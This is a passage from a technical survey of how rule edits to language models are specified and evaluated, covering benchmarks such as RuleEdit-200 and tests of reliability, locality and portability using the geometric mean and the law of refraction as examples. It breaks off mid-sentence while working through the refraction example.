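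Hase and colleagues call the next problem complete corrigibility. A system is corrigible if people can change its behaviour even when it has an incentive to resist. The researchers would like a model to accept any belief that everyone trusts, however strongly it conflicts with the model's existing beliefs, and they want to test editing methods on such hard cases. But nobody knows what would follow from the most radical edits, such as whether a Moon made of cheese would mean that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

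This difficulty is worse for rules than for most facts, because a rule such as the law of gravity supports so many other beliefs. In the version that Slocum and colleagues implanted, Newton discovered the inverse cube law and published it in the *Principia* in 1687. The real Newton used the planets' periods as evidence for the inverse square law. The implanted claim leaves unclear whether the planets in the altered world move differently, Newton had other evidence, or he made a mistake.

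Hase and colleagues do suggest in a footnote that some edits, such as 2 + 2 = 5, may conflict so badly with everything else that no method of belief revision should have to handle them. Whether the geometric mean edit is one of these depends on how it is read. It is easy to accommodate if it only gives a name a new use, but as hard to accommodate as 2 + 2 = 5 if it is a claim about the length of a line in a triangle.

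A related problem is that an edit usually consists of only a prompt and a new answer, without context such as a source, evidence or earlier conversation. A person who read that the geometric mean is √(a + b) would want to know whether this was a new convention, an exercise or a misprint, and would use it differently in each case. For a legal rule, the missing context includes the country and the date from which the law applies. Hase and colleagues also object that evaluations don't separate edits that a model should accept from false claims that it should resist. For example, a developer may want a model to accept a new penalty from the legislature but doubt the same penalty when an anonymous user asserts it.

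The fourth problem is labelling entailments, which means deciding how probable one statement becomes once another is true. Suppose a model is updated with the fact that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. Annotators must then decide what probability the model should assign to the species being venomous. Most people don't know, experts may reasonably disagree, and people are poor at putting numbers on their uncertainty. If half the annotators answer 5% and half answer 60%, the average is 32.5%, which none of them chose.

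Generating labels automatically doesn't remove this problem. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues attach a confidence score to each question and answer that their language model generates. The score measures the model's confidence that it found the answer in the supplied text, not the probability that the consequence holds after an edit. In one of their samples, the question is which college Carl Sagan studied at, and the answer is Cornell University, with a score of 0.67. Sagan taught at Cornell but studied at the University of Chicago.

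Hase and colleagues responded by building a small artificial world in which the right labels can be calculated. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and specified by hand how some properties depend on others. For example, a person who attended a school of architecture is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They generated sentences from this world, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. After an edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related statement should have. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these exact values.

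For a mathematical rule, a calculator can replace the Bayesian model, because it can compute the one right answer from two numbers and the new formula without estimating a probability. Labelling is therefore much easier for the geometric mean than for Hase and colleagues' venomous vertebrate. It becomes harder again when a question goes beyond the formula, as the question about Earth's year does, or when a legal rule contains a vague term.

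### Writing the consequences down

As Hase and colleagues argue, an edit seldom determines all its own consequences. An editor can still decide the missing ones and record those decisions before testing. For the geometric mean, a usable record could be quite short.

- "Geometric mean" now refers to √(a + b) for any two non-negative numbers, including equal ones.
- For three or more numbers, the term keeps its old meaning.
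- The arithmetic mean, multiplication and the lengths of lines in triangles stay as they are.
- A theorem that contains the words "geometric mean" now counts as true only if it is true of the new formula.
- Questions about units and about the history of the term are undecided, and no test should ask them.

The second decision is arbitrary, and another editor might prefer the cube root of the sum. But it is important to decide before seeing the model's answers, because an editor who decides afterward may be tempted to count whatever the model does with 3, 9 and 27 as correct. The last item is just as useful, because a question with no agreed answer can't show whether an edit succeeded.

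When editing facts, Dong and colleagues also add the derived consequences to the edit. An editor could add a theorem about the geometric mean in the same way, but not every instance, because there are infinitely many.

A law of nature needs a longer record. Slocum and colleagues write a "universe context", which describes over several paragraphs a world in which the implanted claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasoning and possible implications. They say the extra detail makes the claim more believable and helps with questions that a formula alone leaves open. Their example is whether the inverse cube law changes the length of Earth's year or some mechanism preserves it.

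The same description is also used to grade the edited model's replies. A language model receives it along with a description of the real world, and classifies each reply by which description it fits, or as ambiguous if it could fit either. This makes the grading much more definite than a bare formula would, but only for points the description covers.

A long description, unlike a short one, can also contradict itself. To make the altered world feel familiar, a writer might state that the year still has 365 days and that the Moon still takes 27.3 days to orbit Earth. Either statement could be true alone, but under an inverse cube law, with the present masses and distances, they can't both be true. A model that noticed the contradiction would be reasoning well but would lose marks under the answer key. It therefore makes sense to work through the calculations before writing the description.

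### How RuleEdit-200 settles the matter

Benchmark designers have to make these decisions for hundreds or thousands of rules at once. They mostly choose rules that raise few difficulties and ask questions closely related to each rule.

RuleEdit-200, by Wang and colleagues, contains 600 samples, one for each form of its 200 rules. The rules come mainly from Wikipedia's mathematics pages and an introductory physics textbook. The mathematics ranges from number theory and geometry to probability and decision theory, and the physics from mechanics to optics. Every rule has to fit in a one-line formula. The researchers left out rules that were very long, heavily conditional or dependent on specialised assumptions. A tax rule with six thresholds and a list of exempt groups, for example, would not qualify. The collection therefore leaves out most of the problems that exceptions and boundaries cause.

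Each rule has a counterfactual target, an altered version that is false in reality. Gemini, Google's language model, helped write the samples, but the paper gives two accounts of its role. According to the main text, Gemini altered the rules, whereas the appendix has a person specifying each altered rule and Gemini filling in a template with the formula, the description, the instance and the test questions. One reviewer with a bachelor's degree then checked everything, corrected the wording, and removed samples in which the forms disagreed or the instance didn't follow from the new rule. Because there was only one reviewer, the benchmark doesn't measure how often two careful people would disagree about what a rule implies.

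The sample for the geometric mean shows which consequences the benchmark includes. The edited model has to reproduce the three forms, with 16 and 9 as the instance, and apply the formula to 12 and 13. Two more questions ask for the formulas for the arithmetic mean and the area of a circle, to check that other knowledge has survived. These choices are consistent with reading the edit as a change of name. The sample doesn't ask about equal numbers, the theorem on the two means or the triangle.

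The numbers 12 and 13 are an unlucky choice because their sum is 25, which makes the answer 5, the same as for 16 and 9. A model that had only learned to answer "5" to any question about the geometric mean would pass. The numbers 144 and 25 would have been better, since they give 13.

Physical laws in RuleEdit-200 raise the same difficulty as gravity, but the benchmark avoids it because its questions don't cover effects on the wider world. One edit changes the law of refraction, which describes how light bends as it passes from one material into another. The real law is n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂, where n is each material's refractive index and θ is the light's angle from a line perpendicular to the surface. The altered law replaces the products with differences, giving n₁ − sin θ₁ = n₂ − sin θ₂. The test question gives n₁ = 1.5, sin θ₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = 1.2, so the right answer is sin θ₂ = 0.2.

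Other inputs give strange results. Air has an index of about 1 and diamond one of about 2.42, so for light entering a diamond the altered law requires sin θ₂ = 1.42 + sin θ₁. A sine can't exceed 1, so no light could enter a diamond from the air. RuleEdit-200 has no question about whether diamonds would still sparkle, which is sensible if the aim is to have clear answers. But a high score would then show only that a model can use the altered formula when a question points to it, not that it had worked out what the new law means for anything else.

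Hase and colleagues object more broadly to counterfactual targets. Nearly all evaluations of editing replace true answers with false ones, but in practice editing is usually meant to correct errors, and earlier work found that implanting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistaken belief. The false formulas in RuleEdit-200 are convenient for testing, but they don't show how well the same methods would correct a formula that a model had learned wrongly.

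### How the legal, medical and historical benchmark settles it

The other benchmark called RuleEdit, by Zhou and colleagues, is far larger and makes nearly opposite choices. Its rules are stated in words and are meant to be true. The table gives its size after quality control and a shortened example from each field.

| Field | Rules | Instances | Example of a rule | Example of an instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
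| Law | 16,482 | 164,672 | Intentionally destroying property of significant value brings up to three years in prison, detention or a fine | Tom destroys property worth $10,000 or more |
| Medicine | 3,186 | 17,539 | Anticoagulants prevent blood clots | Warfarin, a type of anticoagulant |
| History | 3,441 | 46,018 | Giorgio Morini belonged to A.C. Milan from 1976 to 1981 | Morini's club from 1979 to 1980 |

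A fourth set mixes 3,150 rules from each field.

The legal rules are based on a collection of court judgments and 16,000 laws. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write three rules for each law, along with rewordings and ten cases. For medicine, they took 480 classes of drugs from the US National Library of Medicine and had a language model name ten substances in each. The medical rules state what the substances in a class have in common, such as an effect, a use, a mechanism or a chemical structure. The historical items come from ATOKE, an existing dataset of facts that change over time.

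Three annotators scored the items from zero to five, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Their guidelines require each item to be clear and complete, each rule to be accurate, and the instances to differ from one another. Each instance must also follow from its rule without further information. This last requirement matters most for specification because it is meant to ensure that every label is a true consequence of the edit.

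The published legal example doesn't meet this requirement. Applying the rule to Tom requires knowing that $10,000 counts as "significant value", but the rule gives no threshold. It also requires assuming that Tom acted intentionally, which the question doesn't mention. A model that declined to name a penalty for that reason would be giving a careful legal answer but would be marked wrong. Hase and colleagues describe the same weakness in fact datasets, where statements such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" are too vague to count as simply true or false.

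The medical example meets the requirement because the question itself supplies the link between warfarin and anticoagulants. The historical example also meets it, but is hard to call a rule, since it is a fact about one footballer over a fixed period. It covers an open-ended set of questions in a narrow sense, because there are many shorter periods between 1976 and 1981. Answering those questions takes some reasoning about dates, but the answer is always "A.C. Milan". A question about 1980 to 1983 would be harder, and the rule doesn't determine the answer.

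In all three published examples, the answer to the instance repeats the answer to the rule word for word. The model has to recognise that a case falls under the rule but doesn't have to calculate anything. Results on this benchmark therefore give little indication of how well an editor would handle the geometric mean.

The benchmark's rules are meant to be accurate, such as that anticoagulants prevent blood clots, so it also avoids having to work out what else would change if a false rule were true. But the edit may then have nothing to replace. If a model could already answer correctly about warfarin, a correct answer after the edit doesn't show that the edit worked. Adding a true rule is also a different task from overwriting one that the model has learned. Hase and colleagues argue that a benchmark for correcting errors has to identify which models make those errors before they are edited.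 A new drink-driving penalty overwrites an old one, so a test of it would need both provisions and evidence that the model had learned the old one before the edit.

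## Testing whether the edit was learned and stayed contained

An editor who has written down what should follow from a new rule can turn that record into test questions. The record, the questions and the scoring method should all be in place before the edit. Studies of rule editing use three tests from earlier work on editing facts. Reliability and generalisation test whether the model learned the edit, and locality tests whether the edit left other knowledge unchanged.

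### Three averages

Each test produces an average over a set of prompts. Let F be the model before the edit and F* the model after it. Zhou and colleagues write the first two tests as expected scores:

Reliability = E[Score(F*(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from the prompts used in the edit and their new answers.

Generalisation = E[Score(F*(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from rewordings of those prompts.

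E stands for the average, and Score is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the model's answer matches y. Locality has no new answer to match, so He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, compare the two models with each other:

Locality = E[1{F*(x) = F(x)}], with x drawn from prompts unrelated to the edit.

The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. If 150 of 200 unrelated answers stay the same, locality is 75%.

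The table applies the tests to the geometric mean, using prompts from RuleEdit-200.

| Test | Item | A pass shows | A pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Complete the sentence used in the edit with √(a + b) | The model gives the new formula on cue | Whether it learned more than that sentence |
| Generalisation | Give √(a + b) after a reworded sentence | The edit survives a change of wording | Whether the model can use the formula on numbers |
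| Locality, near | Give (a + b)/2 for the arithmetic mean | The edit did not spill over to this neighbour | Whether it spilled over to others, such as the harmonic mean |
| Locality, distant | Give πr² for the area of a circle | The edit did not cause general damage | Whether closely related knowledge survived |

Reliability alone is easy to achieve. When Wang and colleagues used GRACE to edit GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the edited model gave the new answer to 94.5% of the original prompts but only 1.17% of the rewordings. A reworded question is usually too far from GRACE's stored keys to trigger the edit.

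A small change in a prompt's wording can affect whether an edit appears to have worked. After Wang and colleagues used their own method to edit the law of refraction in GPT-J, the model completed a sentence about the law with something close to the altered formula. When asked about the law directly, it produced a formula that matched neither the old law nor the new one.

Running every test on the unedited model is also worthwhile, because a wrong answer after an edit may be a mistake the model already made. Before the edit, GPT-J gave the formula for the geometric mean as a × b, without the square root, in reply to one prompt, but described it correctly in reply to another.

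### Which knowledge should stay the same

For a fact edit, it is fairly easy to find questions whose answers should not change. Moving the Space Needle to Paris should leave Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle. This is harder for a rule edit because people can disagree about which answers depend on the rule. Suppose an edit changes the definition of the geometric mean, and the model is asked for the side length of a square with the same area as a 16 by 9 rectangle. The correct answer before the edit is 12, which is the geometric mean of 16 and 9 under the old definition. If the edit only redefines the term, the answer should still be 12, and the question belongs in the locality test. If the editor meant to change the quantity itself, the question tests a consequence of the edit.

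Putting a question in the wrong test group reverses its score. In the benchmark by Moteu Ngoli and colleagues, a model that changes Valerie Hobson's citizenship but not her husband's fails a test of consequences, though the same answer about her husband would pass a test of locality.

Containment can be harder to judge in physics. To check that the refraction edit stayed contained, Wang and colleagues ask for the formula for a material's refractive index, and the edited GPT-J correctly answers n = c/v, where c is the speed of light in a vacuum and v its speed in the material. But the real law of refraction follows from this formula. Where a light wave crosses a surface, its crests have to line up on both sides, which requires sin θ₁/v₁ = sin θ₂/v₂. Substituting v = c/n gives n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂. In a world with a different law of refraction, either n = c/v or this account of how waves cross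 a surface must therefore be false, so treating n = c/v as unrelated to the edit is a reasonable choice but not the only one.

### Near neighbours and distant prompts

The geometric-mean example shows why a locality test needs both near and distant prompts. After the edit, GPT-J still gave the area of a circle as πr². But when asked for the arithmetic mean formula, it began its answer with "The geometric mean of a and b is". The published output stops there, so it is unclear which formula would have followed.

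One plausible cause is how these editing methods compute a key. Wang and colleagues used a method based on MEMIT, which takes its key at the last token of the subject, and both subjects end in "mean". If the two keys are similar, an update for one will also change the output for the other.

However, the example doesn't prove that the edit caused the mistake, because Wang and colleagues don't print the unedited model's answer to this prompt. GPT-J may already have confused the two means, since before the edit it gave the geometric mean of 3 and 4 as 3.5, which is their arithmetic mean.

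Near and distant prompts should also have separate scores. Wang and colleagues report a single locality figure for each method, and it is at most 52.08% for the methods that change weights. If near and distant prompts count equally, a score of 50% could mean that the model kept all its distant knowledge and lost all its near knowledge, or that it lost half of each. The first result would suggest that the edit is too broad, and the second that it damaged the model generally.

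### Choosing hard items

Recent benchmarks for facts choose near neighbours systematically. In *UNIEDIT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 311,142 test cases from Wikidata, covering 25 fields from astronomy to sports science. Each case contains an edit, a question the edit should affect and one it should not. To find an unaffected question, their program usually picks another fact that contains the edited fact's subject, relation or object. It can then add more facts to form a chain. A language model turns the result into a sentence.

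The table gives examples from the benchmark, with possible counterparts for the geometric mean. The counterparts follow the earlier record of consequences, in which the new formula applies only to two numbers.

| Shared part | Edited fact in UniEdit | Question whose answer should stay | Counterpart for the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The posthumous name of Dou Rong, a Chinese minister | Who is Dou Rong's sibling? | The geometric mean of 3, 9 and 27 is still 9 |
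| Relation | The person to whom a poetry collection is dedicated | To whom is a certain Japanese shrine dedicated? | The formula for the arithmetic mean is still (a + b)/2 |
| Object | The earthquake that caused a geological fault | Where did that earthquake occur? | √(16 + 9) is still 5 |

UniEdit also covers relations with several right answers. If an edit names one discoverer of a type of cell, the model should still be able to produce the names of the others.

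Chen and colleagues found that adding steps to a question left locality unchanged or improved it, probably because a longer sentence looks less like the edit. Questions that shared both the relation and the object with the edit were a harder test than those that shared only the object. For a rule edit, this suggests testing locality with short questions that closely resemble the edited one, such as a request for the harmonic mean of 16 and 9.

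### Do methods that leave the weights alone need a locality test?

Zhou and colleagues do not measure locality. Wang and colleagues leave it out for GRACE and in-context editing because they consider methods that do not update the model's weights less directly comparable with methods that do.

This reason is weak because locality compares a model's answers before and after an edit, and the formula doesn't involve weights. UniEdit made this comparison on three models. GRACE kept almost 100% of the answers that should have stayed the same, and ROME, which changes weights, kept 95% to 97%. IKE, an in-context editing method by Zheng and colleagues, kept only 81% to 84%. Wang and colleagues cite the IKE paper for their prompting baseline. Leaving the weights alone therefore does not guarantee that other answers stay the same, and the missing locality figure might have shown a weakness in the baseline.

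The omission is partly justified, because a user who supplies the new formula only with questions about the geometric mean can't disturb an answer about circles. But a person or program then has to decide which questions need the formula, and a search program could easily supply it by mistake for a question about the arithmetic mean.

The same issue affects Zhou and colleagues' own editor, RTE. They argue that RTE preserves the model's general abilities because it keeps the original weights frozen. But RTE also combines its stored rules into extra vectors and adds them to the model's attention blocks for every question, including unrelated ones. Only a locality test would show how much the vectors affect answers to unrelated questions. As a future improvement, the researchers suggest adding a gate that decides whether to use the stored rules at all.

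### Comparing with the model before the edit

He and colleagues define locality as agreement with the unedited model, so the unedited model itself should score 100%. In their results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on ZsRE, a widely used set of factual questions, it scores 11.49%. This is because they had another language model compare each answer with a reference answer, and LLaMA-2 did not know most of those answers before editing. IKE lowered the score to 1.87%, while ICE, another prompting method, raised it to 23.56%. ICE's score cannot be a measure of preservation, because an edited model cannot agree with the unedited model more than the unedited model agrees with itself.

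In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions, and only about 33% of its answers matched the reference. The other questions cannot be used to test whether an edit destroyed knowledge, because the model did not have that knowledge before the edit.

They also criticise the measure that Meng and colleagues used for ROME, which checks whether the old answer is still more probable than the new one. It detects a neighbour that has taken on the new answer but misses other changes. For example, an edited model that gave the arithmetic mean as a − b would pass as long as it still assigned a higher probability to (a + b)/2 than to √(a + b).

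As an alternative, Liu and colleagues take the k most probable next tokens at the end of a question, before and after the edit, and calculate the share of tokens that the two lists have in common. If four of the top five are the same, the overlap is 80%. To compare the measures, they made 2,000 edits with MEMIT, using a 10,000-fold range of values for the setting that protects other knowledge. From the strongest protection to the weakest, the older measure fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while agreement on the single most probable token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

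This measure is more sensitive, but it covers only the first token of an answer. It would miss a change from "The arithmetic mean" to "The geometric mean", because both answers start with "The". It would also count a harmless change of opening word as damage. For a short list of near neighbours, comparing the complete answers is better.

### Counting matching words

Zhou and colleagues score each answer in three ways. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. Token accuracy is the share of positions at which the two have the same token. F1 ignores order. It combines precision P, the share of the answer's tokens that occur in the target, with recall R, the share of the target's tokens that occur in the answer:

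F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The drink-driving penalty in the paper is "6-month license suspension and a $1000 fine", which has seven tokens if each word counts as one. An answer that gets only the amount of the fine wrong matches six of them, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 6/7. The table compares this answer with two correct ones.

| Answer | Exact match | Token accuracy | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
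| 6-month license suspension and a $5000 fine | 0 | 6/7 | 6/7 | No |
| a $1000 fine and 6-month license suspension | 0 | 1/7 | 1 | Yes |
| The driver loses the license for six months and pays $1000 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | Yes |

The problem is worse when a new rule resembles the old one. If parliament raises the suspension to twelve months, a model that still answers "6-month" after the edit gets an F1 of 6/7, or 86%. The same happens with formulas. "G = √(a + b)" has eight tokens if every symbol counts as one, including the root sign and each bracket. The old formula differs only in its operator, so it scores 7/8 even though the edit should have replaced it. A partial score is therefore hard to interpret without the unedited model's score for comparison.

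Two of the published scores also contradict each other. For GRACE on the historical rules, Zhou and colleagues report an exact-match rate of 98.55% but a token accuracy of 32.14%. This is impossible by their own definitions, because an answer that matches exactly also matches at every position, so average token accuracy can't be lower than the exact-match rate on the same answers. They don't explain the discrepancy, but they may have produced the answers differently for the two measures. The choice of measure also changes which editor looks better, since RTE has a higher token accuracy than GRACE on these rules (59.64%) but a much lower exact-match rate (40.87%).

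### Using a model or a calculator as the judge

A language model can also judge whether an answer means the same as the target. It can accept a penalty worded in a different order and reject a wrong fine, but researchers should compare its verdicts with human ones. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its automatic grading agreed with human annotators on 96% of 250 randomly chosen cases. Wang and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge but report no such comparison.

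Formulas need careful checking because a small difference can change their meaning. After the refraction edit, GPT-J produced n − sin θ₁ = n − sin θ₂ instead of the target, n₁ − sin θ₁ = n₂ − sin θ₂. Without the subscripts, n cancels out and the two angles are equal, so light would never bend. Wang and colleagues label the answer to the reworded question as a failure, but they don't label this one as a failure.

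A better way to check mathematical rules is to have a program put several pairs of numbers into the model's formula and compare the results with the correct ones. The program would accept √(b + a) and reject √(ab), provided that some of the pairs give different results under the old and new rules.

### Teacher forcing

Many editing studies score the edited model using teacher forcing, a technique from training in which the model predicts each token of the target after seeing all the correct earlier tokens. Suppose the target is "G = √(a + b)" and the edited model still predicts a multiplication sign after "G = √(a". The scorer marks that token wrong but then supplies the plus sign, and the model goes on to predict "b" and the closing bracket correctly. In ordinary use, the model has to continue from its own mistake. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026)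 gives this as one reason why editors that do well under teacher forcing often do much worse when the model generates freely, especially after large changes to its weights.

Teacher forcing can also reward a model for fluency. For example, "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation of "Massachusetts" whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues found that, under teacher forcing, Llama-3 predicted 37.6% of the tokens correctly on ZsRE questions it had answered wrongly, and only slightly more, 40.6%, on those it had answered correctly.

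In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such practices inflate results. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three existing collections, and edited each model to correct its wrong answers, applying each edit separately to the original model. Across six editing methods and three models, average reliability fell from 95.6% with the usual scoring to 38.9% with scoring closer to ordinary use, and average generalisation fell from 77.9% to 35.1%.

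The two procedures differ in four ways, so teacher forcing explains only part of this drop. The researchers varied these differences in separate experiments on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions. Put in sequence, the results show how reliability (in percent) falls as the changes accumulate.

| Scoring procedure | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
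| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 |
| Free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 |
| A language model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 |
| No cut at the length of the target | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 |

For ROME, free generation lowered the score by 7.9 points, and letting the answer run to its natural end lowered it by another 22.7. Edited models often gave the right answer, then repeated it or added something false. One correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The lowest scores therefore reflect both failure to learn the new answer and failure to stop after giving it.

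The same problem occurs with GPT-J and the geometric mean. Asked to describe it after the edit, the model correctly wrote "the square root of the sum of the numbers". It then began a sentence about the smallest number greater than or equal to the sum, which contradicts the description if it refers to the same quantity. The answer passes if the scorer stops at the first full stop but may fail if the scorer reads on, so the stopping point must also be set in advance. Wang and colleagues avoid teacher forcing by letting the models generate freely, but they do not say how much of each output the judge reads. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether they used teacher forcing.

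He and colleagues also let models generate freely, with a larger language model as judge. Most of their results come from long series of edits, which cause damage of their own, but they also tested single edits on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On 100 ZsRE items, ROME reached a reliability of 36% and IKE 94%. ROME's low score may partly reflect the type of model, since old knowledge can reappear during reasoning. In one case, an edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began with "Dagobert" but then changed its answer to Clovis I, which was neither the new answer nor the true one. A test that checked only the first word would have counted this as a success. For a reasoning model, a test of the geometric mean has to score the final answer, because the model could write √(a + b), return to the textbook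 formula and end with 12.

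## Testing whether the rule can be used

An edited model can score well on reliability, generalisation and locality without applying the new rule to a new case. For example, it can give the new formula on request, even when the request is reworded, and keep its answer about the area of a circle unchanged, but still get the geometric mean of 20 and 16 wrong. Studies of rule editing therefore use two further tests. Rule understanding measures whether the edited rule appears consistently as a formula, a description and a worked instance. Portability measures whether the model applies the edited rule correctly to cases derived from it.

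A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. After Wang and colleagues edited the law of refraction in GPT-J, the model wrote the formula without its subscripts, which would mean that light never bends. But when asked for the sine of the second angle in a particular case, the model answered 0.2 without showing any working, which is correct under the edited law. Only a comparison of the two answers reveals that they don't express the same rule.

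### Agreement between the three forms

Wang and colleagues define rule understanding only in words, and their definition doesn't specify how to combine the three forms into one score. Suppose a model gets the formula, the description and the instance each right for 80% of the rules. The average is 80%, but the share of rules with all three forms right depends on how many of the errors fall on the same rules.

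| Where the errors fall | Average over the forms | Rules with all three forms right |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the same rules | 80% | 80% |
| Independently of one another | 80% | 51.2% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) |
| Never twice on the same rule | 80% | 40% |

The last column is more useful to anyone who relies on the model, because people who read the model's description of a rule will expect its calculations to match.

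The published scores show that the measure of rule understanding can't simply count the rules whose three forms passed the reliability test. On Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, MEMIT has a reliability of 97.83%, which is 587 correct answers on the 600 samples of RuleEdit-200. Even if the 13 failures fell on 13 different rules, the other 187 rules, or 93.5%, would have all three forms right, but MEMIT's score for rule understanding is 19.63%. That score also can't come from a single all-or-nothing count over 200 rules, because such a count would give a multiple of 0.5%.

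The researchers may have edited one form at a time and then checked the others, which would be a useful test of whether a change to the formula carries over to the description. Different prompts, partial marks or an average over several runs could also explain the numbers. Until the calculation is clear, a score of 19.63% shows that MEMIT did badly on this test but not how many rules it left inconsistent.

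A model's formula, description and calculations can all agree and still follow the old rule, as they do in an unedited model that uses √(ab) for the geometric mean. An editor can check both that the three agree and that they follow the new rule by getting a number from each. The editor puts 20 and 16 into the formula the model writes, follows the model's description with the same two numbers, and asks the model directly for their geometric mean. All three results should be 6. If the formula and the description give 6 but the direct answer is 17.9, the model still uses the old rule when it calculates specific cases.

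### Two meanings of portability

Zhou and colleagues define portability in the same way as reliability, except that the prompts are instances:

Portability = E[Score(F*(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from the instances of the edited rules.

This formula says nothing about how an instance relates to its rule, and the two benchmarks called RuleEdit differ on exactly this point.

| | Benchmark by Zhou and colleagues | RuleEdit-200 |
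|---|---|---|
| Edited rule | Anticoagulants prevent blood clots | The geometric mean of a and b is √(a + b) |
| Instance | The effect of warfarin, given that it is an anticoagulant | The geometric mean of 12 and 13 |
| Right answer | The same as the rule's answer | A number that the rule doesn't contain |
| Work for the model | Recognise that the case falls under the rule | Substitute the numbers and calculate |

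When the instance has the same answer as the rule, testing portability is close to testing generalisation with a more distant rewording. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After 100 edits in LLaMA-2-7B on the mixed set, MEND had F1 scores of 11.5% on rewordings and 12.5% on instances, while their own editor, RTE, had 40.7% and 44.3%. ROME and LoRA also scored slightly higher on instances than on rewordings. If the instances had required an extra step of reasoning, one would expect them to have lower scores than the rewordings.

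The test is still hard. In the same experiment, GRACE scored 94.0% on the edited rules but 4.4% on rewordings and 2.2% on instances, because new wordings and new cases seldom triggered its stored answers. This failure is relevant to statutes, where the main difficulty is often seeing that a provision applies.

On RuleEdit-200, models given the edited rule in the prompt did worse on new numerical cases than on reworded prompts. LLaMA-3-8B answered 65.17% of the reworded prompts correctly but only 38.58% of the numerical cases. The other three models scored 13 to 20 points lower on the numerical cases. Some of these errors may come from mistakes in arithmetic rather than from not knowing the rule.

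An average portability score also doesn't show how failures are distributed across rules. The legal rules have about ten instances each, so a score of 50% could mean that half the rules work in every instance or that every rule works in half its instances. A developer could release a model with the first pattern along with a list of rules to avoid, but a model with the second would be unreliable on every rule. Reporting the share of rules with no failed instances alongside the average would distinguish the two patterns.

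### Why a correct definition proves little

Teachers routinely infer from a few answers that a student has understood a rule. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that this inference is justified for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a short exam can rule all of them out. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes that the middle line has eight will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one or two examples will expose the mistake.

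Let f be an interpretation of a concept, which labels every relevant example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation f that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. Because this definition covers only human interpretations, a language model might answer every keystone question correctly and still have an interpretation that no person would have. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin's false villages.

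Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to use the concept.

- Asked to write an example that met certain conditions, the models failed 40% of the time.
- Asked to change an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, they also failed 40% of the time.
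- Asked whether a given example fitted the concept, they scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. Since guessing is right half the time, this means that about 27.5% of their answers were wrong.

In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, supplied a word that broke it, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. They also learned these concepts in ordinary training, not through an edit. An edit gives more reason to doubt that a model can use the rule it states, because editing directly optimises the model to produce the new statement. Thousands of training texts at least show a concept in use, while an edit may include the new geometric mean in only one formula, one sentence and one calculation.

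### Choosing the numbers

The idea of a keystone set is still a good guide to writing test questions. The editor lists the mistakes the model is likely to make and picks numbers for which each mistake gives a different answer. For the geometric mean, the model might keep the old rule, repeat the 5 from the edited instance of 16 and 9, use a fifth of the sum (which also fits that instance), or confuse the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean.

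| Numbers | New rule | Old rule | Repeated 5 | Fifth of the sum | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 12 and 13 | 5 | 12.49 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 20 and 16 | 6 | 17.89 | 5 | 7.2 | 18 |
| 100 and 21 | 11 | 45.83 | 5 | 24.2 | 60.5 |

The pair 2 and 2 can't show whether the edit had any effect, because the old and new rules give the same answer. The pair 12 and 13, which RuleEdit-200 uses, detects a model that has kept the old rule, but not one that repeats 5 or takes a fifth of the sum. The pair 20 and 16 detects all three mistakes, as well as use of the arithmetic mean, but an answer of "about 18" could come from either the old rule or the arithmetic mean. The pair 100 and 21 also detects all four mistakes, and it makes a wrong answer easier to diagnose because the old rule and the arithmetic mean give very different answers.

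No single pair rules out every wrong formula. Dividing the sum by six also gives 6 for 20 and 16, but it gives about 20.2 for 100 and 21. Testing more pairs rules out more wrong formulas, but some always remain.

The refraction question in RuleEdit-200 is better designed. With n₁ = 1.5, sin θ₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = 1.2, the edited law gives

sin θ₂ = n₂ − n₁ + sin θ₁ = 1.2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.2.

The real law, known as Snell's law, gives

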